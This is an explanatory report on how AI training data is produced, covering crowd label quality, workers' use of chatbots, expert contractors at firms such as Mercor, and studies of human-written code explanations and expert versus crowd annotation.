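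REALM is designed for cases with a correct answer. On questions of taste, it could assign low reliability to people who consistently hold a minority view. Ghiasvand and colleagues cite a different approach by Davani and colleagues, who trained models to predict each annotator's label separately. These models did better than models trained on the majority vote.

Disagreement can also reveal a problem with the question. After reading annotators' comments about "everyone" and "no one", Hartmann revised the categories for future work. The language models in the same study mostly followed the instructions as written, so they were less likely to expose the inconsistency. The best model was right 94.5% of the time, well above the human majority.

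Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether people disagree because certain items are ambiguous. They had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers, once by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and once by choosing the better answer and saying how much better it was. Two people judged each pair. They disagreed strongly on about a tenth of the pairs in each format, but only about a quarter of these pairs were the same in both. With just two judgements per pair, some of this difference is probably due to chance. Still, the small overlap suggests that a developer should try rewording the question before discarding an item as ambiguous.

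### Paying for work that nobody uses

Some disagreement comes from people who aren't paying attention. Hartmann recruited 41 Prolific workers who said they had English language skills, and discarded the work of 23 of them. The labels cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but because those 23 workers also had to be paid, the cost per 100 usable examples was $93.33.

Hartmann first removed annotators who scored below chance on questions that required them to open the surrounding discussion, then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. The second rule discards many people however carefully they work, so the exclusion of 23 people doesn't mean that all of them were inattentive. The same rule kept only two of the seven local students. Their cost of $68.75 per 100 examples is lower than the filtered crowd's, but it doesn't account for this filtering, which would raise it to about $240.

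### Workers who ask a language model

A worker can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct measurement. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all at least weekly ChatGPT users, with records of 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it. The rate did not rise over more than three years, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

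The true rate may be higher, because about three-quarters of these workers regularly used other AI services, which the researchers could not observe. Workers also used AI for labeling tasks. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's optional detector does not check. Workers were paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 decided cases in which the instructions clearly banned AI.

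The platform seems to matter a great deal. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) gave 250 people a short survey about drones and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected it in under 10% of Prolific participants but over 80% of those on Mechanical Turk, though they could not confirm individual cases. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) reports that fully automated respondents made up 11% to 16% of the sample on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on other platforms. Most of these automated respondents looked more like traditional bots than language models.

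Copied answers weaken a vote because they are not independent. If two of three workers submit the same model's answer, that answer wins whatever the third worker says. When 1% of workers copy at random, this happens in about 3 votes in 10,000. When 80% do, it happens in 89.6% of votes, by the same arithmetic that made the majority of three reliable. The Dawid–Skene method may even give copied answers more weight, since workers who always agree with one another look reliable. The labels might still be accurate, given how well the best models did in Hartmann's study, but the developer would be paying several people for one model's answer.

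Copying is harder to deal with in written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds, and 44 of them had noticed model-written responses. These researchers identified the responses mainly by an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work, neither of which is proof. Most of the 44 removed such text, but six kept at least some of it without marking it. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers used ChatGPT more often on longer and better-paid tasks, and writing a demonstration is usually both.

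## Who writes expert data, and how is it collected?

Developers can't correct a written answer by taking a vote among annotators, so those who want good demonstrations have to choose writers carefully and pay other people to review their work. Large AI companies buy much of this work from data firms such as Mercor, which recruits professionals and manages them as contractors. A few organisations have also published datasets of answers written by employees, volunteers or paid writers.

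### From job offer to training record

Dzieza (2026), in *You Could Be Next*, interviewed more than 30 people who produce data for AI companies. One of them, identified by the pseudonym Katya, said she lost her job in content marketing because of ChatGPT. Mercor first had her talk on camera to an AI interviewer named Melvin, which asked detailed questions about her résumé. A few weeks later, the company offered her a place on a project. She signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed software that monitored her computer.

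Some roles also require a test. For the part-time work advertised in Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, applicants submit a résumé, talk with the AI interviewer for three minutes and complete a short paid assessment. Three minutes is too short to learn much about what someone knows, so Mercor probably relies mostly on the assessment to screen applicants.

Katya joined hundreds of people already at work. Each wrote a prompt that someone might give a chatbot, then the ideal answer, known in the industry as a "golden output", and then a rubric, a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. One task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. On some projects, workers also write a reasoning trace, which sets out every step towards the answer as if the chatbot were thinking to itself.

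Suppose an accountant takes on a task like this, though a much shorter one. She invents a question from a bakery owner and drafts an answer, and a reviewer corrects it. The finished record might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "I bought a $24,000 oven on 1 July. It should last eight years and then be worthless. My books deduct the whole price and show a profit of $10,000 for the calendar year. What did I really earn?" |
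| Answer | "About $32,500. Spread the oven's cost over the eight years you'll use it. That is $3,000 a year, or $1,500 for July to December. Your tax return may follow different rules." |
| Rubric | Deducts $1,500 for the oven; gives a profit of $32,500; warns that tax rules may differ |
| Reviewer's note | The draft deducted a full year's $3,000 and gave a profit of $31,000. Corrected. |

SFT uses only the first two rows. Developers can use the rubric to grade a model's own answers, in a test or during reinforcement learning. The reviewer's note affects SFT only through the corrected answer.

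AI companies sometimes want only prompts that their current model gets wrong, which workers call "stumpers". The worker keeps changing a prompt until the model fails. This avoids paying for answers the model could already give, but the work gets harder as models improve. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week but by late 2025 was lucky to finish one, because the model kept finding the right papers, even on obscure theories and languages. A dataset made only of stumpers may also contain few ordinary requests. This is a drawback if, as the InstructGPT results suggest, training data should resemble the intended use.

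### What the work pays

Crowd workers earn the least. In a 2018 study, Hara and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tasks on Mechanical Turk and found a median wage of about $2 an hour. Only 4% of workers earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. Workers often spent seconds or minutes on a single label.

Vetted contractors usually earn an hourly rate. Nieman Lab describes journalists who work this way on Scale AI's platform Outlier, where tasks include labelling data, drafting test prompts and checking the accuracy of answers. Mercor's advertisement for generalists offers $50 to $60 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week, and is open to postgraduate students and to graduates with two or three years of experience. Mercor paid $21 an hour for a project that involved tagging Instagram videos for Meta.

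Domain experts can earn much more than generalists, but many don't. *Geophysics Expert*, a Mercor listing on AITraining.jobs, offers $80 to $90 an hour for designing and reviewing tests based on mineral exploration data. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, gives hourly pay of $20 to $185 for Mercor's contract roles and up to $1,000 at its competitor Surge AI for start-up chief executives and venture capital partners. An earlier Slashdot summary, *College Grads Are Pursuing a New Career Path*, gives $30 to $160 for graduates with specialist knowledge. A generalist at Mercor can therefore earn more per hour than some specialists.

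These advertised rates don't account for unpaid time. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a screenwriter, waited five weeks for a project that managers kept saying was about to start. A television writer regularly switched off the clock when he exceeded the target time and finished the task without pay. Someone who spends five hours on a task and bills for three and a half at $50 an hour earns $35 per hour worked.

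### The firms in the middle

The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* uses leaked documents to report that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor has told investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its biggest customers.

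The business was still growing at the end of that period. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in July that the company's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June, which is about $167 million a month (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*). In November, he announced a $750 million investment at a $20 billion valuation, twice that of a year earlier (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

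Contractors receive about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026), which summarised a report by The Information. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects 46% next year. At that margin, contractors would receive at most 54 cents of each dollar clients pay.

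By these figures, one demonstration takes four hours of work at $50 an hour, or $200. If that is two-thirds of the price, the client pays roughly $300. The same money would buy about 730 labels at the 41 cents or so that Hartmann paid on Prolific.

Most of the experts in Mercor's network can't be working regularly. Foody writes of more than five million of them "getting paid" to train models, but the company told Dzieza that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Two-thirds of $614 million over 26 weeks is nearly $16 million a week, or about $525 for each of those 30,000 people. At $50 an hour, that is roughly ten hours of work.

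Mercor's main competitors include Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake, a careers network for students that now recruits AI trainers. Snorkel AI, a smaller supplier of training data, raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

All these firms compete for a small number of customers, so losing one can hurt. Dzieza writes that about half a dozen AI companies buy such data in bulk, through contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a cyberattack in March and had not resumed it by July, according to Zhidongxi. Mercor is now trying to sell to banks, software companies and other businesses, and it forecasts that model builders will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

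None of these revenue figures measures spending on SFT. Mercor also sells rubrics, model tests and simulated office software for training AI agents, and it has not published how much of its revenue comes from written demonstrations.

### Checking an answer without an answer key

When an accountant writes an answer for a baker, anyone can check her arithmetic, but someone has to judge whether her explanation would help him. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* compares this kind of judgement to editing, and data firms check written answers much as a publisher would.

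Collection starts with a style guide. Its rules might include answering the question first, explaining technical terms and noting anything that varies by country. Without a guide, two accountants could write equally sound answers in such different styles that a reviewer wouldn't know which to prefer.

Reviewers also need to interpret the guide in the same way. In calibration, several of them grade the same answers separately, then compare scores and discuss the differences before they start on real work. Managers can repeat the exercise later to see whether anyone has become stricter or more lenient. Close agreement shows only that the reviewers apply the same standard, which may still be a poor one.

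A second reader can catch mistakes like the full-year deduction, but may miss them if they only check the answer against the rubric. On Katya's project, the same person wrote the ideal answer and the rubric. If the accountant had forgotten about tax, she would probably have left it out of both, and a reviewer who only ticked off her criteria would have approved the answer. It is safer for the reviewer to list what a good answer needs before reading hers, but this takes longer, and the reviewer has to know the subject as well as the writer does.

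Fact checking is slower still, because somebody has to compare each claim with a source. Suppose an answer contains 20 factual claims and the writer gets each one right 98% of the time. If errors are independent, about a third of answers will contain at least one error. A checker who catches 80% of errors would reduce that to about 8%, but not if the checker shares the writer's misconceptions.

### Deadlines, cancellations and mismatched skills

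Mercor paused Katya's project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. In an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes that companies hired and dismissed her on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible".

Experts' work and pay are unstable partly because of how AI companies develop models. For example, a company finds that its model is weak at chemistry and asks a data firm for chemists. The chemists write one batch of tasks, then wait while the company trains on it and checks the results. The company may then ask for something slightly different, such as only organic chemistry, or it may have enough data or switch suppliers. If the new instructions make each task slower, the data firm's original quote no longer covers its costs, so it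 cuts pay or tells people to work faster.

Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed described this pattern. Katya later joined a project almost identical to her first, but she also had to stump the model, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. When Mercor closed the Instagram project, it invited the project's roughly 5,000 workers to do the same job under a new project name for $16 an hour instead of $21. The new project had no team leaders to answer questions.

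Time pressure can damage the data. A retail specialist was writing stumpers about inventory dashboards when Mercor cut her target time from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her prompt harder. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human. As a result, the client received a chatbot's guess about what goes wrong in a shop instead of the specialist's knowledge it was paying for.

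These accounts can't show how common such shortcuts are, because people with complaints may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Dzieza also met workers who were doing well, including a playwright who earned $10,000 a month. A Mercor spokesperson said that many of the complaints came from people who expected a full-time job from project-based work. Three groups of workers have filed class-action lawsuits, arguing that Mercor controls them so closely that it should treat them as employees.

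Workers' skills don't always match their tasks. An aspiring screenwriter had to record himself giving financial advice over the phone. His ignorance of finance did little harm if the client only wanted natural-sounding speech, but a model trained on the transcript would also learn from the advice. The people answering workers' questions may lack expertise too. Lawyers, scientists and designers complained of contradictory instructions from managers in their twenties who barely understood the workers' fields. When the television writer and his colleagues asked for guidance, they were sent a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and told to use their judgment.

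### Real work and other people's secrets

Invented tasks tend to be neater than real ones. A manager's request may leave out relevant facts, and the finished spreadsheet may reflect weeks of corrections by colleagues. To get real examples, OpenAI and Handshake asked contractors for files from their past and current jobs, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which summarises a report in Wired. They wanted both the original request and the final document, presentation or code, preferably from work that had taken hours or days. This pair has the same structure as a demonstration, although the OpenAI instructions quoted in the report give the purpose as measuring how well models perform.

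The files usually belong to an employer or client. OpenAI told contractors to remove personal and confidential information first, and offered a ChatGPT-based tool to help. Lawyers warned that this relies heavily on each contractor's judgement of what is confidential, and that contractors could miss details embedded in code or data. Deleting names may not be enough. If a consultant removes a client's name from a plan to close the only paper mill in a small town, anyone who knows the industry can still identify the client.

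A contractor who uploads such a file may also break a confidentiality agreement, even if nobody recognises the client. The employer may never find out, since the contractor's work for the data firm is secret too. Once the file has left the employer's systems, its safety depends on every company that holds a copy, and data firms can be attacked, as Mercor was in March.

One solution is to ask someone with the authority to share the material. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes a Mercor advertisement for a start-up founder or chief technology officer who could authorise access to a large working codebase. Mercor said a few had accepted. Such a person can give the employer's consent, but the code may still contain customers' information.

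Another solution is to invent a company. On Mercor's "world-building" projects, a team of lawyers, bankers or consultants receives shared email accounts and calendars and produces a hundred or more documents for an imaginary business, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team then writes tasks based on the documents. This exposes no real client, but it takes a lot of work. One worker described several 16-hour days. Invented records may also leave out problems that make real work difficult, such as missing attachments and contradictory emails.

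### Human-written datasets that anyone can inspect

Most commercial data stays private, but several organisations released human-written datasets in 2023 and 2024. Databricks, a data software company, held a contest among its staff, and more than 5,000 employees wrote about 15,000 prompts and answers. The company told them not to use generative AI and to choose only questions they could reasonably expect to answer correctly. The dataset, databricks-dolly-15k, covers everyday tasks such as brainstorming, summarising and answering questions about a passage.

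More than 13,500 volunteers wrote OpenAssistant Conversations, including both the users' messages and the assistant's replies. They produced about 161,000 messages in 35 languages and rated the quality of one another's work, with an average of just under three ratings per message. The AI company Hugging Face paid writers to produce the 10,000 examples in No Robots, nearly half of which are open-ended writing tasks. The company describes the writers as skilled but says little about who they were. For the Aya Dataset, about 3,000 volunteers wrote or edited some 204,000 examples in languages they spoke fluently, 65 in all.

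None of these projects required contributors to be experts in the subjects they wrote about, so comparing one of these datasets with crowdsourced labels would provide little evidence about the value of professional knowledge.

### Whose standards does the model learn?

The OpenAssistant developers surveyed their contributors and found that 89% were men and that the median age was 26. If a user asks whether to lend money to a brother who never pays it back, young men who volunteer for an open-source software project may advise setting firm boundaries more often than older people who have supported relatives for decades. That advice isn't factually wrong, so a fact check won't reveal the imbalance before the model learns it.

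When only a few people write the training data, each writer's habits can have a large influence on the model. Databricks' employees wrote about three examples each on average, so one person's frequent use of exclamation marks would have little effect. The InstructGPT set averaged about 325 training prompts per contractor, so one writer's habits could appear in hundreds of examples.

Recruitment narrows the group further. In an advertisement for generalists, Mercor asks applicants who aren't postgraduates for a bachelor's degree "from a prestigious institution", and Surge AI promotes its network of Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey partners. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) reports that OpenAI works with music students from Juilliard and former investment bankers. These people may know their fields very well, but they also share ideas about what makes a good memo or melody. A village shopkeeper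 who asks for help with a loan application may need something quite different from a banker's memo.

The client decides what data to buy and can reject answers that break its rules, so a contractor who would have written a blunt answer may write a cautious one. Contractors often can't tell whether the rules make sense for the model's users, because they don't know who the client is or what the project is for. Their confidentiality agreements also prevent them from describing the work in detail, so users can't find out who wrote the model's examples or which rules the writers followed.

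## Why pay programmers to explain their code?

Confidentiality agreements keep most expert-data projects secret, but Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (January 2023) described one. It reported that OpenAI had hired about 1,000 remote contractors over six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 60% of them labelled data such as images and audio clips. The other 40% were programmers who wrote examples of software engineering to train OpenAI's models.

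A developer in South America described taking a five-hour unpaid test for OpenAI. For each problem, he had to explain his approach in written English before writing the solution. If he found a bug, he had to describe it and say how to correct it instead of just fixing it. He thought OpenAI "most likely" wanted to train a model on people's step-by-step thinking, and Semafor also reported that the company appeared to be collecting code with human explanations. This is plausible, but the developer was guessing from a hiring test, and employers often ask for explanations just to see whether an applicant understands the code. OpenAI declined to comment.

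These programmers were closer to vetted contractors than to domain experts. Semafor noted that such contractors typically lack a computer science degree and advanced coding knowledge, but can write the basic code OpenAI hoped to automate.

OpenAI had already started buying code in early 2022, when its researchers asked Jonathan Siddharth, chief executive of the staffing firm Turing, to recruit programmers to complete specific software tasks as training data for GPT-4. Semafor later reported that the researchers had found that adding code to the training data improved a model's reasoning. Siddharth argues that further progress depends on data that isn't on the internet. He has an interest in saying so because Turing sells such data, but explanations of code are a good example of what he means.

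### One bug, three training records

Suppose a clinic needs a function that counts the pills for a course of one pill a day. The course includes both the first day and the last, but a programmer writes this:

```python
def pills_needed(first_day, last_day):
    return last_day - first_day
```

For a course from day 3 to day 7, the function returns 4, which is one pill too few. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. A developer could use it to write any of three training records, each with the clinic's request and the faulty function as the prompt.

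| Record | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|
| Label | "Buggy" |
| Corrected code | `return last_day - first_day + 1` |
| Explained correction | "The patient takes a pill on the first day, the last day and every day between, so I would count all of them. Subtracting gives the number of steps from the first day to the last, which is one less than the number of days. Add 1: `return last_day - first_day + 1`" |

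The label teaches the model that this function is wrong for this request. A model trained on many such labels may learn to recognise suspicious code, but the label would be the same if the function had crashed.

The corrected code shows where the mistake is and what to write instead, but not when the same fix applies. A hotel guest who arrives on day 3 and leaves on day 7 stays four nights, so plain subtraction is correct. A model that learned to add 1 whenever it subtracts two days would charge the guest for an extra night. The explained correction gives the reason for adding 1, which could help the model tell the two cases apart. A model could also learn the distinction from corrected code alone, though it would probably need more examples.

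An explanation can also help while the model is writing its answer. Once the model has written that the patient takes a pill on both the first and last day, "+ 1" becomes more likely. A wrong diagnosis would make a wrong repair more likely in the same way. This only works if the explanation comes before the repair, as it did in OpenAI's test.

The extra words also make up much of the text that SFT trains the model to predict. If the explanation has 60 tokens and the code has 15, four-fifths of the tokens are prose, much of which the programmer could have phrased differently.

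### What public code leaves out

OpenAI had previously trained its models on code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects. Such code usually shows the finished function without the reasoning behind it. Programmers can record their reasons in a commit message, a note attached to each saved change, but they often don't. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) read about 1,600 messages from five busy Java projects for *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* and found that around 44% omitted what had changed or the reason for it. They were fairly generous, since they accepted a link to a discussion as a reason. Software can often work out what changed by comparing the two versions, but somebody has to write down the reason.

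Comments inside the code don't supply the missing explanations. Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, collected about 116,000 corrected Java methods from GitHub and found that only around 20% had comments. Many of the comments were of little use, such as "Argh!!! This method is WRONG!"

Some projects are much better documented. In *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024) found that 98.9% of commits to the component that stops programs when a computer runs out of memory included a reason. But training a model mainly on explanations from such projects would expose it to little of the everyday code that most programmers write.

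Crowd workers are unlikely to supply the missing explanations. *Recruiting Participants With Programming Skills* (Tahaei and Vaniea, 2022) surveyed 613 people who said they could program, recruited from four crowdsourcing platforms and a university mailing list. It included five basic screening questions, such as what a compiler does. Only 27% of the crowd participants answered all five correctly, compared with 89% of the computer science students on the mailing list. Among crowd participants who called themselves developers, the figure was 40%.

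Someone who fails these questions can still click "buggy" and be right by luck, and a majority vote may correct the label if they are wrong, but they are very unlikely to guess a correct diagnosis. The students' results suggest that an AI developer doesn't need senior engineers to explain simple bugs, which fits with OpenAI hiring people who could write only basic code.

### Tests check the code but not the reason

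A developer can check the corrected function by running it. If it returns 5 for days 3 to 7 and 1 for a course that starts and ends on day 3, it is probably right. The explanation is harder to check. Suppose the programmer had written, "Python counts days from zero, so add 1." This is false, but the code would still pass both tests, and SFT would train the model on the false explanation along with the correct code.

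In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) asked a version of InstructGPT to explain what was wrong with faulty programs and then repair them. Its repairs were often right even when its explanations weren't. In a sample of 50 explanations, 14% contained no criticism, though every program was faulty. When people wrote the explanations, the researchers checked the repairs by running tests but had to read the explanations to check them.

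Reading every explanation is slow, so other researchers use indirect checks. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LeDex*, accepted a model's explanation whenever the repair that followed it passed the tests. This check would let through the false claim about counting from zero. *BatCoder* (2026) describes a stricter method, in which a model documents a program and then tries to rebuild it from the documentation. The more closely the new code matches the original, the higher the documentation scores. "Subtract the first day from the last and add 1" would score well, although it gives no reason.

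### Explanations written afterwards

An explanation can describe the code correctly but be wrong about how the programmer solved the problem. The clinic's programmer may have added 1 on a hunch, seen the tests pass and only then worked out why. OpenAI discouraged this in its test by asking applicants for their approach first, but an applicant could still have solved the problem before writing the plan.

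A tidy explanation leaves out the search for the bug. This matters little if the aim is to teach a model why the code is right, but it matters more if the model is to learn how to find bugs. The programmer may have tested the function on a one-day course, seen it return 0 and realised that it was skipping a day. A model could use the same method on other bugs, but only if the programmer wrote it down.

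Researchers often deliberately create explanations after the code is written. In *Explaining Competitive-Level Programming Solutions using LLMs* (2023), researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a contest problem with a person's finished solution and asked them to explain the solution. Human authors rated the explanations positively, and a model that received them as hints wrote better programs. But the hints came from the answer, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had become better at solving problems. The researchers suggested fine-tuning on such explanations but left open whether this would help with new problems.

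### Training with and without explanations

Chen and colleagues tested human-written explanations with CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, a model trained mostly on code, and a public set of 974 beginner-level Python tasks. On about a third of the tasks, none of the model's 30 attempts passed the tests. For each of these tasks, annotators hired through Surge AI picked a faulty program, wrote down what was wrong and how to fix it, and then repaired the program with as few changes as possible. Each sample took 27 minutes on average and cost $23, or about $51 an hour.

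The researchers trained one copy of the model on 44 of these samples to turn a faulty program and its explanation into a repair. This copy then read the annotators' explanations for 128 other tasks and produced a working repair for 78 of them. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these 78 repairs. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on different solutions to the same tasks and tested all of them on 100 new tasks.

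| Programs used for fine-tuning | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Reference solutions supplied with the tasks | 22% |
| Annotators' own repairs | 33% |
| Model repairs guided by annotators' explanations | 36% |
| InstructGPT's repairs, guided by its own explanations | 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt |

The final model was fine-tuned only on the tasks and the repaired programs, but another model used the annotators' explanations to make those repairs. Before fine-tuning, that other model solved 13.8% of the tasks within ten tries when given the right explanation and only 4.0% when given an explanation of a different program, so the content of the explanations mattered.

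It is less clear that the explanations produced better training data than the annotators' own repairs. The difference is only three percentage points on 100 tasks, and the two models did equally well when given ten attempts. Both kinds of repair beat the reference solutions by a wider margin, perhaps because the reference solutions were less like what the model would have written.

Jiang and colleagues included explanations in the training answers. They collected 13,735 model-written explanations with working repairs, mostly for programming-contest problems, and fine-tuned three models to repair code both directly and after explaining the bug. Their software did not score the faulty programs. After fine-tuning, StarCoder-15B's success rate at repairing its own faulty programs rose from 6.9% to 16.3% when it repaired them directly, and from 6.4% to 16.6% when it explained the bug first. The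 other two models also improved, and explaining first made little difference for them either.

This doesn't show that the explanations were useless in training. Each model learned from both formats, so the explanations may have improved its direct repairs too. They did improve the models' own explanations. Developers rated StarCoder's at 1.7 out of 5 before fine-tuning and 2.6 after. Better explanations are useful to someone who wants to understand a bug, even if the repaired code is no better.

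Vitale and colleagues tested whether comments help models fix bugs. GPT-3.5 wrote five one-sentence comments for each Java method, covering points such as what it does and why it exists. They fine-tuned CodeT5+ and DeepSeek-Coder with and without these comments, then tested each version on methods with and without them. When the test had no comments, training with comments slightly reduced the share of methods that the models corrected exactly, from 3.3% to 2.8% for CodeT5+ and from 5.6% to 5.1% for DeepSeek-Coder. When the test had comments, training with them raised the share from 3.7% to 9.8% for CodeT5+ and from 7.9% to 12.8% for DeepSeek-Coder.

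The models evidently learned to use comments but did not get better at fixing code without them. The gains are also larger than a programmer should expect, because GPT-3.5 wrote the comments from the corrected code. In the clinic example, a comment such as "counts every day, including the last" would nearly reveal the fix. Vitale and colleagues used the corrected code to find out how much ideal comments could help.

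Models might also benefit from the format of error information without using its content. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested this by training one copy of a small code model on information about how programs had failed, and a placebo copy on the same kind of information attached to the wrong tasks. On tasks that the model usually failed, the untrained model and the copy trained on real errors each solved eight, while the placebo copy solved ten. These numbers are too small to show that the content had no effect, and the model had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Still, few studies of explanations include such a control, so some of their gains may come from practice with the format.

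### When students wrote the explanations

The explanations don't have to come from experienced programmers. Pădurean, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback*, asked over 700 students in an introductory C programming course to act as tutors. For each faulty program, the students tried to find an input that would make it fail, then saw a corrected version and wrote feedback for an imaginary classmate. The researchers collected 1,920 pieces of feedback and used 1,903 to fine-tune two small models.

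An expert judged 77.3% of a sample of the students' feedback correct. Two experts then judged the models' feedback.

| Model | Simple prompt | Carefully written prompt | Fine-tuned, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 56.7% correct | 71.7% | 86.7% |
| Phi3-3.8B | 55.0% | 80.0% | 88.3% |

The fine-tuned models were therefore more accurate than the students whose feedback they were trained on. Fine-tuning shortened Llama's feedback from 256 words to 48, close to the students' average, and the researchers suggest that shorter answers left less room for mistakes. Each faulty program had about 63 pieces of student feedback, so averaging over many writers may also have helped, as it did for the models trained on chess games.

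The experts tested the models on the same 30 programs that the students had written about, so the models may have learned these particular bugs instead of a general skill. The models also received the corrected program in the prompt, which meant they only had to explain a known repair.

The students had an easier job than OpenAI's contractors because they had seen the answer. Even so, understanding the bug mattered. Students who had found an input that made the program fail wrote correct feedback 84.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the others. The study shows that beginners can write useful training data when the task is small and someone else has already solved the problem.

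### What programmers can still add in 2026

In 2023, Semafor wrote that there was "a high likelihood" that OpenAI would hit major roadblocks in its efforts to automate coding. By February 2026, engineers at major technology companies were saying they had stopped writing code, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*.

Much of the training that used to need written demonstrations now uses programs that score other programs. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to review and correct its own code. The trained model can do this without running the code, and competes with GPT-5.1 on some difficult tests.

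Models also write many of the explanations. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on other models' reasoning about contest problems and reached 61.8% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, without reinforcement learning. Removing solutions that failed when run lowered the scores, so the researchers prioritized varied problems over correct solutions.

*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes a way to base explanations on facts. The researchers ran about 30 million functions, recorded what happened at each line and had a model turn the records into plain language. For the clinic's function, such an explanation would correctly show that 7 minus 3 gives 4, but not that the patient needs five pills, because the code doesn't contain that information.

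There is now little reason to pay a programmer $23 to explain a beginner's bug. In the student study, GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, was already right 96.7% of the time with a carefully written prompt. But programmers can still add information that isn't in the code, such as whether the clinic counts the last day, either in an explanation or in a test that expects five pills. If a model writes both the function and its test, it may make the same wrong assumption in each, and the test will pass.

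Larger projects depend on more of this kind of information. ReflexiCoder notes that its method does not address work across a whole codebase, long-term restructuring or changing requirements. An engineer may know that a slow piece of code has to stay because one customer's old software relies on it. A model can't work out the reason from the code or the tests if nobody has recorded it.

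## Do expert annotations produce better models than crowdsourced ones?

Expert labels tend to produce better models than crowd labels when the task is hard. On easy tasks the difference can almost disappear, and in one medical study crowd labels produced slightly better results. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which different groups label the same texts. The researchers then train the same model on each group's labels and test every version on the same new texts.

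### An easy task and a harder one

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. Suppose a customer writes, "The schnitzel was superb, but the waiter ignored us." In the easier task, annotators choose which of five topics the sentence judges (food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general) and whether each opinion is positive, negative, neutral or conflicting. The correct labels here are "food, positive" and "service, negative". In the harder task, they also mark the words that name each topic, here "schnitzel" and "waiter".

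Thirty German-speaking crowd workers from Prolific labelled 200 sentences each. Three workers labelled every sentence, at a total cost of £0.41 per sentence. Students in computing subjects did the same work for course credit. Gemma 3, a language model, labelled each sentence five times. The researchers combined the labels from each of these three sources by majority vote. The expert labels came from one doctoral student with experience of this kind of labelling.

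The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each set and measured its F1 score out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that the model finds. On the harder task, the model scored 65.5 with the crowd's labels, 66.2 with Gemma's, 69.3 with the students' and 71.5 with the expert's. On the easier task, all four versions scored between 84.9 and 86.4.

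The crowd did poorly on the harder task partly because marked phrases are difficult to combine. One worker may mark "waiter", another "the waiter" and a third "the waiter ignored us". All three have understood the sentence, but a majority had to agree on the topic, the opinion and the phrase, so the complaint about service would be left out of the training data. If each worker marks the right phrase 40% of the time and their mistakes all differ, at least two of the three mark it only 35.2% of the time, so voting does worse than relying on one worker. The crowd workers often marked too many words or split a phrase into pieces, and their final set had noticeably fewer labels than the expert's.

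Expertise doesn't explain why the students did better than the crowd, because most people in both groups had little or no labelling experience. The students took several weeks and the crowd took two days, so the students may have been more careful.

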